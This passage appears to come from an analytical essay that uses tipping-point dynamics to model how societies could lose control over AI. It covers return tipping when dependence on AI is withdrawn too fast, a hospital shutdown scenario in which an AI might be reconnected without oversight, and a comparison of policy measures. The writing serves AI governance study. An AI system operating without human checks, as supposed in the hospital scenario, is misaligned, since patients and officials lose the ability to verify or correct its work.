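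The good equilibrium is at 1.5 + 4h + √h, the basin boundary is at 1.5 + 4h − √h and the collapsed state is at 0. When h is 0.1, close to the threshold, the good equilibrium is at 2.22. Moving the forcing back to h = 0.5 raises this equilibrium to 4.21 and the boundary to 2.79. If the change is instantaneous, the state is still at 2.22, which is now below the boundary, so it falls to 0.

Ritchie and colleagues simulated this reversal at two speeds. When the middle four-fifths of the change took about 2.5 time units, the system followed its equilibrium and did not collapse. When it took about 0.8, the system collapsed, even though the forcing was moving away from the threshold throughout.

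In a related example, a pulse of forcing rose slightly past a threshold and returned at the same speed. The slowest pulses caused collapse because they spent too long beyond the threshold, while somewhat faster ones were safe. In a range of still higher speeds, the system collapsed again, this time because it could not adjust fast enough. The fastest pulses were safe because they ended before the system could respond. Speeding up a reversal can therefore move it from a safe range into a dangerous one.

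Return tipping can occur if the system is basin unstable on reversal, meaning that its present state lies outside the basin of the good equilibrium at the level to which the forcing returns. The basic cubic equation does not meet this condition. Lowering p moves the boundary down, away from the state, so while control holds, people can remove the pressure at any speed without causing return tipping.

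### Switching off AI where people depend on it

Suppose a hospital has 100 units of work a day, with AI doing 40 and staff doing 60. Without AI, the hospital would hire and train until its staff could do all 100 units, closing 63 per cent of any shortfall in six months. But if the shortfall exceeds 15 units, overworked staff quit faster than the hospital can replace them.

Switching the AI off permanently in one day creates a shortfall of 40, and staffing collapses. If the hospital withdraws the AI evenly over 15 months, the shortfall stays just below 15 and staffing recovers. Staffing may also recover from a brief shutdown, though patients could suffer during it. If staff capacity falls by 5 units a month while the AI is off, the hospital has three months before its staff can do only 45 units. By then, restoring the AI would still leave a shortfall of 15.

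This would be a failure of health care, and it would lead to a loss of control over AI only if something else followed. For example, a hospital in crisis might reconnect the AI without its earlier oversight, because patients are dying and nobody is left to check its work. A government that ordered the shutdown to protect human control could then end up with less control than it had before.

The hospital could switch the AI off at once and still avoid this outcome by postponing 30 units of non-urgent work, which would reduce the shortfall to 10. Officials could also stop the dangerous model and leave a weaker one running. If an AI system is already doing severe damage, an immediate shutdown may be the lesser harm even if some institutions fail.

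Return tipping concerns the rapid removal of something people already depend on. A pause in development leaves existing services in place, so return tipping is not a general argument against pausing AI. OpenAI's training pause in August, for example, did not remove any models from hospitals. If dependence keeps growing, a later shutdown will be harder to survive, which is a reason to pause earlier and to prepare for withdrawal before it becomes urgent.

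### A limit or faster correction?

Suppose a government can adopt only one of two measures and does not know which route the danger will follow. The first is a limit that stops AI delegation from rising much further. The second is a programme to make institutions correct faults twice as strongly. The table shows the result of each measure, if it works, under the models from earlier sections.

| Source of danger | No measure | Limit | Stronger correction |
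|---|---|---|---|
| Level: pressure rises to 0.5 | Control lost | Kept, because pressure stops at 0.3 | Kept, because the threshold rises to 0.77 |
| Shocks: pressure stays at 0.2, noise at 0.3 | 24% risk in ten years | 24% | 0.4% |
| Speed: the landscape drifts at 0.4 | Control lost | Kept, if the drift stops early enough | Kept, because the critical rate rises to 0.5 |

If both measures work, stronger correction is at least as good as the limit in every row. But the government also has to consider how likely each is to work. Suppose it gives the limit a 70 per cent chance, because rivals may evade it, and the correction programme a 40 per cent chance, because nobody has tried it on this scale.

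If the three sources of danger are equally likely, the risk of losing control is 28 per cent with the limit (the average of 30, 24 and 30) and 45 per cent with the correction programme (the average of 60, 15 and 60). The limit is the better choice unless the government thinks there is more than about a 77 per cent chance that the danger comes from shocks.

With the three sources still equally likely, the correction programme also becomes the better choice if its chance of success exceeds about 63 per cent. The government could learn more about that chance by trying the programme in a few hospitals and software companies and timing how quickly they recover from staged faults.
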